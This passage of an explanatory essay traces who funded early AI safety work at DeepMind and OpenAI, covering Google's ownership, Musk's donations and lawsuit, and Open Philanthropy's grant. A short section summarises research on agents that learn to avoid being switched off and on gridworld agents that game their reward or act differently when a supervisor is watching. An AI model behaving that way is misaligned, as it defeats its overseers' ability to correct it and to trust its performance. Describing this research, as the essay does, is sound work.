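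Hassabis did have some leverage. Many of his staff felt more loyal to him than to Google, and Google did not want them to leave for Facebook or Apple. Hodson thought this loyalty and the good publicity DeepMind brought in gave Hassabis considerable power over his only shareholder. That power helps explain why Google had interfered so little by 2019. But a company that depends on its owner for money cannot easily threaten to leave. A source also told Hodson that Alphabet had made the founders wait two more years before they could leave with their full payout from the sale.

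Google also had financial reasons for refusing. It had paid more than $500 million for DeepMind, was still covering its losses, and had pressed the lab for commercial results, such as software to improve battery life on Android phones. Techyes argued that Google could hardly get its money's worth from something like a nonprofit.

The talks failed in April 2021. Hassabis told employees on a video call that DeepMind would not get a more autonomous structure, and that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review its work. The founders had wanted a board that could stop Google from controlling the technology alone.

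Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to catch up with its competitors, according to *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023). Hassabis ran the combined unit, Google DeepMind, until August 2026, when he moved from chief executive to chairman, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (Axios, 2026).

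### The first safety researchers

None of the known conditions of the sale required DeepMind to employ safety researchers, and the technical safety team seems to have formed separately. At least one DeepMind researcher, Laurent Orseau, was publishing on safety by mid-2016. With the arrival of Krakovna, Leike and Ortega, a team certainly existed by the end of that year, though its members may have begun working together a year or two earlier.

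Krakovna had recently finished a doctorate in statistics at Harvard. She and Tallinn were among the co-founders of the Future of Life Institute. Leike came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. Marcus Hutter had supervised both his doctorate and Legg's. Ortega had been a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Pennsylvania.

The safety-motivated funders have a better claim to have supported DeepMind's safety team through these connections than through their shares. DeepMind found two of the team's first three known recruits at the two institutes, which depended heavily on grants and donations, some of them from people who feared advanced AI. Donors may therefore have helped to support people DeepMind could later hire, which is different from paying them once they worked there.

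DeepMind's safety team is easy to confuse with its ethics unit because *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics unit for artificial intelligence* (2017), a news agency report, presented the ethics unit as a response to fears that AI could escape human control. The ethics unit's task was to study how new technologies affect society.

### Switches, grids and human judges

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute asked whether a person could switch off a learning machine without teaching it the wrong lesson. Their example is a robot that can sort boxes indoors or do the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, a person has to run outside, stop the robot and bring it in.

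Suppose a robot earns 10 points a day for carrying boxes outdoors and 6 for sorting indoors, but rain interrupts the outdoor work on half of all days. Going outside then earns 5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors even when it's sunny, although its owners only wanted to keep it dry. In the same way, a robot might learn to avoid the person who switches it off.

Orseau and Armstrong found that the outcome depends on how the machine learns. Many reinforcement learning programs estimate the reward that will follow from each action. In a method called Q-learning, the program updates this estimate using the reward it has just received plus the estimated value of the best next action, whether or not it takes that action. A person forcing it to do something else therefore does not lower the estimate, and the robot still learns that carrying is worth 10. Another method, Sarsa, uses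 the action the program actually takes next, so every forced stop lowers the estimate. A small change to Sarsa removes the problem. The proof for Q-learning assumes that the program keeps trying every action in every situation forever, which no real robot can do, so the paper's result about learning rules is still far from a finished off switch.

Leike, Krakovna, Ortega, Orseau, Legg and three colleagues then built eight small test games, described in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). In each game, a program moves around a grid of squares and receives a reward. A second score, hidden from the program, measures how well it does what the designers actually want.

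In four of the games, the program's reward can differ from its hidden score. One is a simplified version of the CoastRunners boat race, in which the program can collect points by going back and forth over one marked square without completing a lap. In another, the program loses points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, though the designers never want it to take the shortcut. The other four games test whether a program copes with difficulties such as a layout that changes after training. The team tried two of the stronger learning programs of the day, A2C and Rainbow, and neither handled the games satisfactorily. In the boat race and the supervisor game, both learned to get a high reward while doing badly on the hidden score.

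The games judge a program by a score it cannot see because people often leave out things they care about when they give instructions. They measure the harm that such gaps can do, but do not show how to close them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Leike and colleagues, sets out a plan for that, building on a 2017 paper that DeepMind wrote with OpenAI. People judge samples of a program's behaviour, a second program learns to predict their judgements, and the first one trains to score well on those predictions. Where a task is too complicated for people to judge unaided, such as writing a long novel, other programs would help them by summarising the plot or checking the grammar. The plan was a research agenda, and most of it had yet to be tested.

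None of the three papers served a product that Google was selling, and they offered little of immediate use to an engineer trying to save electricity in a data centre or extend a phone's battery life. This counts against the customer explanation, at least for the team's published work.

### The accounts

DeepMind had to publish yearly accounts in Britain even after Google bought it. The table takes its 2016 figures from Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research*, its 2017 and 2018 figures from BNN Bloomberg, and its 2019 figures from Bloomberg. Adding sales to the loss gives a rough estimate of DeepMind's spending.

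| Year | Sales | Loss | Sales plus loss | Sales as a share of that sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £40.2m | £123.5m | £163.7m | 25% |
| 2017 | £54.4m | £302.2m | £356.6m | 15% |
| 2018 | £102.8m | £470.2m | £573.0m | 18% |
| 2019 | £265.5m | £476.6m | £742.1m | 36% |

Over the four years, DeepMind sold about £463 million of services and lost nearly £1.4 billion. In 2016 all of its sales were to other parts of Alphabet, which paid handsomely for such services, according to Hodson. Google's side of the business therefore supplied most of DeepMind's sales income and covered its losses.

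Google at first covered DeepMind's losses partly by lending it money. At the end of 2018 DeepMind had £1.04 billion of debt due within a year, including an £883 million loan from its owner, and it had written assurances of support for at least another year. In 2019 Google's Irish subsidiary waived a loan of £1.1 billion, along with the interest. The waived loan was more than four times DeepMind's 2019 revenue.

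Most of DeepMind's spending was on people. Staff and related costs, which include travel and office equipment, rose from £44.2 million in 2015 to £104.7 million in 2016, and staff costs reached £398 million in 2018. The accounts do not list the safety team separately. As a rough guess, a team of ten costing £300,000 each would have cost £3 million in 2017, about 1.5 percent of the £200 million that Hodson reports DeepMind spent on staff that year. That would have been a very small expense for Google. The £2 million that DeepMind first raised from Thiel and others would have covered about a week of its staff and related costs in 2016.

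Google earned most of its money from advertisers, so its customers indirectly paid for DeepMind's safety research. That does not show that customer demand led to the research, because people buying search advertisements in 2016 were not asking DeepMind to study whether a robot would resist being switched off.

### What the investors can still claim

Google passes the timing test because it funded the safety team from the start and for years afterwards. As the owner, it could also have shaped or closed the team, though it seems to have left the research largely alone. But there is little sign that Google bought DeepMind to reduce AI risk, so it is not a safety-motivated funder. Tallinn, and less certainly Musk, had that motive but no longer had money in the company, and the founders seem to have secured the ethics board themselves.

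It is more debatable whether the safety team would have existed without the investors. On the most favourable view, they kept DeepMind in business long enough for its founders to choose their buyer and set conditions, and those conditions made the laboratory independent enough for Legg to build a safety team inside a company focused mainly on products.

Sources disagree about DeepMind's finances, which makes it harder to tell whether the company needed the investors to survive until 2014. Mallaby's reviewers write that money troubles led DeepMind to sell. Hodson writes that it had plenty of cash and planned to fund research by designing games, so Hassabis did not need to sell. DeepMind issued new shares in December 2013, which might explain the difference, since the company could have had fresh cash while Hassabis dreaded raising the next round. Either way, the cash came from investors and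 would have strengthened his bargaining position with Google. But Thiel deserves the most credit for the early years. He provided 70 percent of the first £2 million, and had told an audience in 2009 that his great fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive.

Google did not interfere much with DeepMind's research before 2019, whether because of the contract, Page's sympathy or the fear that staff would leave. It is harder to show that the safety team depended on this independence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* drew half its authors from Google Brain, which had no safety-motivated investors or similar contractual conditions. This suggests that Google would tolerate safety research without being forced to, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a few people writing a paper is less than a group with its own recruits and research agenda.

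Tallinn's own reasoning further weakens his claim. He argues that other investors would have replaced his money. If he is right, DeepMind would have survived without him, and he cannot take credit for its later safety team. If he is wrong, he helped DeepMind survive, but he also helped speed up the technology he feared.

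## Elon Musk's donations to OpenAI

Musk tried to buy DeepMind in 2014 but failed, and the following year he helped found OpenAI to compete with it. He gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He counts as a safety-motivated funder because fear of advanced AI was among the reasons he gave at the time. But his money supported the laboratory as a whole, through general gifts and office rent, and he did not ask OpenAI to do safety research in any of his emails that have become public.

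### The promise behind the $1 billion

OpenAI began as Altman's idea. In May 2015 Altman, who was running the startup investor Y Combinator (YC), emailed Musk to ask whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation.

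According to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million. On 22 November 2015 Brockman sent Musk an early draft of the announcement. Musk answered within two hours that they needed a much bigger number to avoid sounding hopeless beside Google and Facebook. He suggested announcing a commitment of $1 billion and added, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

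Musk seems to have wanted the figure largely for recruitment. In December he told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. A researcher with an offer from Google would want to know that OpenAI could still pay salaries in a few years. Musk may also have meant the promise, since he wrote that the commitment was real.

Donors gave OpenAI far less than the announced $1 billion. Its tax filings show about $133.2 million in charitable contributions between 2016 and 2020, according to OpenAI (2025), a motion asking the judge to reject Musk's claims without a trial. Musk did not make up the difference. The commitment had no deadline, and OpenAI had said that it would spend only a tiny fraction of the money in its first years, so the shortfall did not clearly break the commitment. But by late 2017 OpenAI wanted far more than its donors were giving, and Musk still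 did not offer to cover the shortfall.

Brockman took notes of a meeting with Musk that November, and OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces part of them. According to the notes, Musk said he had not expected to supply 70 percent of the cash and complained that people named on OpenAI's website had contributed nothing. Brockman also wrote that Musk was of course not going to put his personal money on the line or give up on Mars. Evidently, nobody was counting on the November 2015 promise by then.

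### From $100 million to $38 million

In March 2023, Musk wrote on Twitter that he had donated about $100 million to OpenAI. Two months later, he told CNBC that it was around $50 million. After he first sued OpenAI in early 2024, the company said it had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk's own lawyer put the sum at about $45 million. Judge Gonzalez Rogers gave the amount as approximately $38 million and treated it as undisputed in her January 2026 ruling, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

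The tax filings rule out the highest of these figures. If other donors gave more than $90 million of the $133.2 million, Musk cannot have given more than about $43 million. He probably quoted the first two figures from memory, and the figure fell once lawyers had to match it to payments.

Musk's donations were also hard to trace because he did not give cash to OpenAI directly. Until OpenAI obtained its own tax-exempt status, he gave to YC.org, its fiscal sponsor, a charity that accepts tax-deductible gifts for a project that does not yet qualify for them. He later used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. Donors to these funds get the tax deduction immediately, but the fund owns the money and they can only advise on where it goes. Anyone searching public tax returns for gifts from Musk to OpenAI could easily miss most of them.

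Higher figures still circulate. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit as jury unanimously rules his claims were* reported about $44 million even after the trial. The gap may come from non-cash contributions, which OpenAI's lawyers treated separately, or from people repeating OpenAI's ceiling of $45 million as the total.

Of the $38 million, Musk spent $12.7 million on OpenAI's office space between September 2016 and September 2020. He gave the remaining $25 million or so mostly or entirely in quarterly gifts of $5 million during 2016 and 2017.

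Losing Musk's quarterly gifts would have seriously hurt OpenAI, which was still small. In early 2016 it was offering new recruits a $175,000 salary and a target bonus of $125,000, and by July 2017 it had 55 employees. If each cost $300,000 a year, the payroll was $16.5 million, less than the $20 million a year Musk was giving. OpenAI also had to pay for computers, so his gifts did not cover all of its costs.

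Unlike Tallinn's investment in DeepMind, Musk's donations arrived while OpenAI's safety team was taking shape. Amodei had joined OpenAI by August 2016, and Christiano was leading its alignment research in 2017. Musk kept paying OpenAI's rent for two and a half years after he left the board, just under $10 million in all, and made his last payment on 14 September 2020. The rent payments supported OpenAI's staff generally, not safety researchers in particular.

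### Emails that two sides in a lawsuit selected

Most of the evidence about Musk's motives comes from messages that he and the other founders wrote between 2015 and 2018. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection on an online forum, combines emails from the court case with others that OpenAI published on its website in 2024. The messages are better evidence than recollections because nobody writing in 2016 knew that OpenAI would become famous or that Musk would sue it.

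However, the two sides in the lawsuit chose which emails to release, and both had reason to leave out anything unhelpful. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that his co-founders had promised to run a nonprofit, while OpenAI wanted to show that he had agreed to a for-profit company and demanded control of it. Some passages in the released emails are blacked out, and the founders also talked by phone and in person.

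In a 2017 call, according to notes that OpenAI released, Musk asked how to move from a nonprofit to something that is essentially a philanthropic endeavor "and is B-corp or C-corp or something". A C-corp is an ordinary American company, and by a B-corp the founders meant a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Musk's lawyers quoted only the words "philanthropic endeavor" and wrote that he had insisted OpenAI essentially remain one, which suggests that he was defending the nonprofit rather than discussing how to move beyond it.

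Timestamps in OpenAI's releases may also be wrong. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), a second post, gives Altman's reply to an angry email from Musk the same time, to the minute, as Musk's email. The court's version dates the reply to the next day.

### Fear of AI and fear of DeepMind

Musk explained his reasons in April 2016, when a journalist asked him to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called Musk's warnings about AI "hysterical". Musk wrote that powerful technologies had always been double-edged and that AI was arguably the most powerful of all. He thought it wise to proceed with caution and make sure that no single company or person controlled it. "That is why we created OpenAI," he wrote.

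That meets the motive test because he gave the reason while he was donating. He wrote it for a newspaper, and people tend to sound nobler in print, but his private emails express a similar fear more crudely. In February 2016 he told his co-founders that DeepMind's chance of success might exceed 10 percent within two or three years. Three days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its winning would be very bad news, because he believed its philosophy was to have one mind rule the world.

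Musk feared AI but paid for more of it because of how he understood the danger. If the worst outcome is that one company controls a machine far more capable than anyone else's, a second laboratory makes that outcome less likely. Brockman explained this reasoning in answers that he drafted for Wired magazine in March 2016 and sent to Musk for approval. Brockman wrote that if many AI systems had roughly equal abilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. Musk replied that this sounded good.

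An unnamed correspondent had already raised the main objection with Musk in January 2016, warning that releasing AI as open-source software would not solve the safety problem and could make the world more dangerous. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Sutskever explained that if AI improved very suddenly and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough computers build the unsafe one first. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk answered, "Yup."

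Spreading AI widely protects people against a tyrant who controls it, but offers little protection against an AI that nobody controls, because each additional laboratory is another place where people could lose control of one. A second laboratory also puts pressure on the first to hurry. Tallinn later blamed the founding of OpenAI for wrecking DeepMind's plan to build a lead and then slow down.

Musk's reply suggests that he understood the second danger, but his emails discuss the first, and especially DeepMind, much more often. He had once owned part of the company and had tried to buy the rest, so it is difficult to separate his fear for humanity from rivalry. But reducing AI risk was plainly one of his recorded reasons.

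### What Musk pressed for

Musk pushed hardest on hiring. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's new staff, and suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk offered to call anyone who was wavering. He wrote to the new team that recruiting the best people mattered most. When Brockman asked for guidance on pay in February 2016, Musk told him to go higher and do whatever it took, or DeepMind would beat them.

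That month he also asked for a significant result within six to nine months, so that talented people elsewhere would notice. In June 2017, after Sutskever explained that OpenAI needed roughly ten times as many specialised chips, Musk proposed finding the cheapest way to ensure that a lack of computing power did not hold OpenAI back.

As a co-chair and leading donor, Musk could get his way at OpenAI when he cared about something. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million, on terms that included promoting Microsoft's products. Musk wrote that the offer made him feel nauseous, and said he would rather have no contract and no guarantee of supply than agree to "evangelize". Altman went back to Microsoft, which dropped the promotional terms within four days and kept the full $50 million discount. Musk's influence could have shaped a research programme,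 but in this case he used it to protect OpenAI's independence and reputation.

The table lists the main occasions when safety came up in the published emails.

| Date | Who raised it | The point | Musk's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | Altman | Safety should be a "first-class requirement" | Agreed with the whole plan |
| November 2015 | Altman | The board must consent before OpenAI releases technology that could endanger humanity | Objected to the legal structure and did not mention this rule |
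| January 2016 | An unnamed correspondent | Open-source AI could be dangerous | Forwarded the message and agreed with Sutskever's answer |
| January 2018 | Altman | The safety team has concerns about a plan to raise money | Agreed that staff should have a say |
| January 2018 | Brockman | OpenAI must put more effort into safety | Forwarded an argument for attaching OpenAI to Tesla |
| April 2018 | Altman | A draft charter commits OpenAI to research on making AGI safe | "Sounds fine" |

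In *OpenAI Email Archives*, somebody else brought up safety each time, and Musk either agreed or wrote about something else. He never proposed a safety project, recommended a safety researcher or asked how the safety work was going in these emails.

The absence of an email in which Musk insisted on safety research is moderately strong evidence that he never wrote one. His side was trying to show that his gifts had a specific charitable purpose, and such an email would have helped them. However, the lawsuit was about money, control and legal form, so the lawyers may not have been interested in emails about research.

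Musk may have cared about safety even though he didn't ask for it. Altman had offered to make safety a first-class requirement before Musk gave OpenAI anything, and a donor has little reason to demand what his partners have already promised. Musk had also funded safety research through a 2015 gift to the Future of Life Institute, so he may have thought OpenAI had a different purpose. He still does poorly on the control test, because he had plenty of influence over OpenAI but neither earmarked his money for safety nor, as far as the emails show, used that influence on behalf of a safety team.

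### The break over control

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's leaders believed donations would not be enough. Sutskever wanted to expand from 600 specialised chips to 5,000, which would cost $12 million plus $5 million to $6 million a year to run. He thought OpenAI could ultimately build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. In notes from November, Brockman estimated that OpenAI could use at most $150 million in 2018. Musk's $20 million a year would have covered less than a seventh of that.

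After a meeting in July, Brockman reported that Musk thought a nonprofit had been the right structure for OpenAI at the start but might not be any more. On 11 August, an OpenAI program beat the world's best players of the video game Dota 2 in one-on-one matches, and Musk wrote that night that it was time for the next step. The founders spent the following weeks negotiating over a for-profit company.

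They disagreed about who would run it. In messages from early September, Brockman and Shivon Zilis, who acted as Musk's liaison with OpenAI, discussed his demand for 50 to 60 percent of the shares. He also wanted to be chief executive, according to OpenAI. On 13 September Musk described the board he wanted. He could appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats, giving him an initial majority. New investors and independent directors would join until the board had perhaps 16 members, leaving him with a quarter of the votes. He described that as the least he would be comfortable with.

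Musk wrote that his initial control would "change quickly", but his own rules would have let him prevent that. Adding a director required the agreement of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could block a new one. With four seats, Musk could have kept the board at seven indefinitely.

On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake. They argued that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an AGI dictatorship, which Musk himself worried Hassabis might create, so it made no sense to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They believed him when he said he did not want to control AGI in the end, but the negotiation had convinced them that absolute control was extremely important to him. They also asked Altman why he wanted the title of chief executive and whether AGI was really his main motivation.

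Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. The founders could either leave and start something of their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a startup. This is the clearest condition in any of his published emails, and it concerned OpenAI's founders and its legal form. By then he had probably made all of his quarterly gifts.

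Altman wrote back the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit, and told Zilis that the for-profit plan had annoyed Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Zilis reported that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to continue as a nonprofit. In October, according to OpenAI, Musk also asked for two extra board seats, a promise that Brockman and Sutskever would not quit for some time, and an agreement that they would not recruit OpenAI's staff for another venture. The two never accepted these terms.

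Brockman's private notes give part of the reason. On 6 November he wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they formed a for-profit company three months later "then it was a lie". Musk's lawyers treated this as an admission that his co-founders were deceiving him, while OpenAI presents it as the reason they refused to make the commitment. The notes fit OpenAI's reading fairly well, but Musk had already heard in September that everyone was happy to remain a nonprofit, and Brockman admitted that Musk could correctly say they had not been honest with him in the end.

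Reid Hoffman, another founding donor, covered salaries and running costs while Musk withheld his money. This period is useful for the counterfactual test because it shows what happened to OpenAI when one large safety-motivated funder stopped giving. The safety team survived, and in January 2018, about four months after Musk's email, Altman consulted its members about a plan to raise money by selling a new digital currency to the public. They had many concerns, and OpenAI abandoned the plan soon afterwards, although Musk had come to oppose it too.

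The interruption is weaker evidence about 2016, when the team was new and other donors had less reason to step in. Musk was also still paying the rent, so the interruption shows at most that by late 2017 the team no longer depended on his quarterly gifts.

### The fig leaf

On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He was reacting to a chart that showed Google far ahead in papers submitted to a leading AI conference. He argued that OpenAI needed much larger donations and a stronger board, and said he would otherwise reduce his involvement to nearly nothing.

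Brockman sent a long reply that night, hoping to keep Musk. He argued that OpenAI's biggest advantage was the moral high ground, and that to hold it they had to try their best to remain a nonprofit and put increasing effort into the safety problem, "rather than the fig leaf you've noted in other institutions". He added that it did not matter who won if everyone died. He thought OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years.

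This is the strongest sign in the emails that Musk cared how much safety research a laboratory did. He had evidently complained to Brockman that other organisations did only a token amount, although no published email contains the complaint. He may have had DeepMind in mind, since Hassabis had asked him to join its ethics board. Brockman must also have expected a promise of more safety work to appeal to Musk.

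However, Musk did not take up Brockman's promise. A few hours later he forwarded an email from Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to work at Tesla, Musk's car company. Karpathy argued that OpenAI could never match Google's spending as things stood, and that its best hope was to attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow", with sales of self-driving cars paying for AI research. Musk wrote that Karpathy was exactly right, and that Tesla was the only path that could even hope to rival Google, though its chance of success was small.

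According to OpenAI, its staff did not want to work for Tesla. Musk resigned from the board on 20 February. He told the team that he would pursue AI at Tesla and that they should try to raise billions of dollars a year in their own way. That December, he estimated that OpenAI had zero chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google without a dramatic change.

OpenAI kept a substantial safety group, and a year after Musk left, safety was one of its three main areas of work. But the team existed before Brockman made his promise, and Musk left too early to hold anyone to it. The charter that OpenAI drafted in the spring of 2018 made a similar commitment to safety research, and there is no sign in the emails that Musk prompted it.

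### What the gifts were for

Musk sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. His main claim was breach of charitable trust. A donor creates a charitable trust by giving property and making clear that the recipient must use it for a particular charitable purpose. If Musk had created one, OpenAI could not simply decide to use the money for something else.

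Musk argued that he had paid for a nonprofit that would develop AI openly, for the public. His lawyer said that Altman took the contributions knowing that he could not use them to enrich himself. There was no written contract. When Gonzalez Rogers asked why anyone would give tens of millions of dollars without one, the lawyer answered that the two men had been very close and that their relationship was "built on trust".

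OpenAI said the gifts came without conditions. Its founding certificate described its purpose very broadly, as funding research, development and distribution of technology related to AI. OpenAI argued that a donation for a charity's general purposes creates no trust that the donor can enforce, and that OpenAI's tax filings and audited accounts reported no restricted gifts of the kind Musk described. Musk's money had also gone through YC.org and the donor-advised funds, which owned it before they passed it on, so OpenAI argued that he had no power to attach conditions and no right to sue.

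When the judge refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring in March 2025, she called the question of whether a trust existed a "toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she left that question to a jury. She noted in her ruling that neither side had identified an occasion when YC.org or a fund failed to send Musk's money to OpenAI as directed.

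Musk's side of the case has some support from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who has no stake in it. After Altman told Microsoft in March 2018 that OpenAI was planning a commercial venture, Scott wondered whether the big donors knew. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort in order to build something closed and for-profit. Scott was an outsider guessing at what the donors wanted, but he did so years before anyone sued.

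The trial began in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk testified that he had given the venture his time, money and reputation. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), he said he left after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit company and would not give him a fair share of it. That weakens his claim, because a donor who insists on a nonprofit would not normally ask for shares. Altman and Brockman testified that he had demanded control and stopped donating when they refused. The Decoder (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyers told the jury his donations came without conditions.

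The two accounts differ less than they seem to on who paid for safety. Musk complained that OpenAI had stopped being an open nonprofit, not that it had diverted money meant for safety research. Even if the jury had accepted everything he said about the conditions on his gifts, the money would still have been general support for an open nonprofit laboratory. He would have met the control test for OpenAI's legal form but not for its safety team.

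### The verdict

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued OpenAI after the legal deadline set by the statute of limitations. This defeated both of his claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that it would be unfair to keep), and the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form.

The deadline differed by claim. According to The American Bazaar, the jury had to decide whether the harm in the first claim dated from before 5 August 2021, three years before Musk filed the federal case. For the second claim, the date was 5 August 2022, two years before he filed. Musk had argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 removed the limits on investors' profits. OpenAI answered that he had known about the for-profit company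 since 2019, when Altman sent him the announcement in advance and he asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest.

The jury's finding was advisory, so the judge made the final decision. She accepted the finding the same day, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" to support it (Michigan Public, 2026). The related claim against Microsoft also failed.

William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, insisted that the decision was substantive, not technical, because the jury had found that Musk delayed his claims until he could use them against a competitor. The jury's answer was narrower. It implies that Musk knew, or should have known, about the alleged harm before the deadline, but not that he waited on purpose. It also leaves open whether a trust existed, what his co-founders promised him, and whether they broke those promises.

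The finding that Musk sued too late also adds nothing to what the emails show about his motives, because the timing of his suit is a separate question from whether he donated out of fear of AI or to spite Google. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the jurors also never reached OpenAI's argument that Musk had himself behaved badly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business.

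Musk said that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. He said publicly that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he also said that the ruling created a precedent for looting charities. An appeal would mostly concern when the time limit began to run. If he won a new trial, jurors might finally have to decide what the gifts were for, but they would be judging the intentions he had made clear to OpenAI, which may not include all his reasons for giving.

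## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI and its board seat

In March 2017, while Musk was still making quarterly gifts to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy announced that it would give the laboratory $30 million and that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board. The grant is the clearest documented case of an early backer of DeepMind or OpenAI giving money to reduce AI risk, and Open Philanthropy seems to be the only early backer that also gained a role in overseeing safety work. But OpenAI was already doing safety research before the grant, and very little of what Karnofsky did on the board is public.

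### The request and the offer

According to Open Philanthropy (2017), OpenAI approached it about possible funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy instead proposed a general support grant of $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other board member, oversee its safety and governance work. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, lists the grant on the same terms.

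If Open Philanthropy had agreed to the request, it would be much easier to argue that a safety-motivated funder paid for OpenAI's safety team. Instead, it gave general support, which OpenAI could spend on robots, video games or chips. Open Philanthropy may not have lost much, since earmarks are easy to get around and a board member can ask about the whole budget. It wrote that the case for the grant depended on the partnership, although it thought general support would probably do some good in any case.

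The request also suggests that OpenAI wanted to do more safety research before Open Philanthropy had any say there. Charities often ask donors for whatever the donors like to fund, but Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were already working at OpenAI, so it had people to spend the money on. Open Philanthropy did not publish the sum OpenAI first had in mind.

In June 2015, when Altman first described the laboratory to Musk, he proposed that five people should govern it: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Open Philanthropy's main funder Dustin Moskovitz, and himself. The message is in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Moskovitz did not join the board, but the head of Open Philanthropy did 21 months later.

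### Why Open Philanthropy wanted a seat

Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, had not always thought that AI was a good use of charitable money. In 2011 he doubted that Yudkowsky's institute deserved support. In a January 2023 interview, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, the podcast host Patel reminded him that he had said in a 2014 conversation that he could see how to do a lot of good in Africa but not how to improve the far future. Karnofsky said he had changed his mind partly because he had thought about the question for longer and partly because AI had advanced quickly, which made its risks easier to picture.

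By 2017 he and his colleagues had a five-step argument for the grant, which they set out on its web page and at public events.

1. AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did might arrive within 20 years. Even if that is unlikely, it is the case in which preparing for AI would matter most.
2. If it happens, the few laboratories at the front of the field will have far more influence than organisations that only study the risks. Besides OpenAI and DeepMind, Open Philanthropy thought that a startup called Vicarious might belong in this group, but Vicarious published too little about its research for anyone to be confident.
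3. Donors cannot get into most of these laboratories. At an event in New York in May 2017, whose transcript Open Philanthropy (2017) published, Karnofsky said that it could not really fund Google Brain or DeepMind to work on safety. OpenAI was in effect an industry laboratory that happened to be a nonprofit, so it could take a grant.
4. A director who visits often gets to know the best researchers, learns how the field works and can affect what the laboratory does. Karnofsky planned to go to OpenAI about once a week.
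5. This influence leads to more safety research. Karnofsky hoped to change OpenAI's culture until safety was as interesting and prestigious to AI researchers as their usual work.

The second step has held up well, at least as a judgement about OpenAI, which became one of the most influential companies in the world. The third is weaker than it looks. Karnofsky pointed out in a December 2017 talk, transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *SF research event 2017-12-4 Open Phil half* (2018), that DeepMind had a safety team. He thought this was partly because of concern raised by "a bunch of tiny non-profits". If he was right, people without shares or a board seat could sometimes persuade a company as large as Google.

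The last two steps depended on Karnofsky persuading the other directors. He expected to argue for work on alignment "to the extent that there is promising work to be done", for serious analysis of the policy problems that AI might cause, and for good basic research. Only the first is safety research, and he attached a condition to it. The third could just as easily make AI more powerful. Open Philanthropy announced no target for the number of safety researchers at OpenAI or for OpenAI's spending on them.

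Open Philanthropy expected the size of the grant to surprise people, and explained that it was willing to invest a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large effect. At the May event, Karnofsky compared this to venture capital, where nine out of ten investments can fail if the tenth does well enough. That may be a sensible way to give away billions of dollars, but it makes a single grant hard to judge afterwards, because a donor who expects most grants to fail learns little from one failure.

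At a San Francisco event in June 2017, according to a transcript from Open Philanthropy (2017), he suggested that the organisation could measure progress in the field as a whole by counting the people working on safety, asking its most trusted advisers how good they were, and repeating the exercise two years later. The same count for OpenAI alone, taken in 2017 and again in 2020, would be better evidence about this grant than almost anything either organisation has published.

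### Advisers who worked at OpenAI

Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Christiano, were also its technical advisers. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

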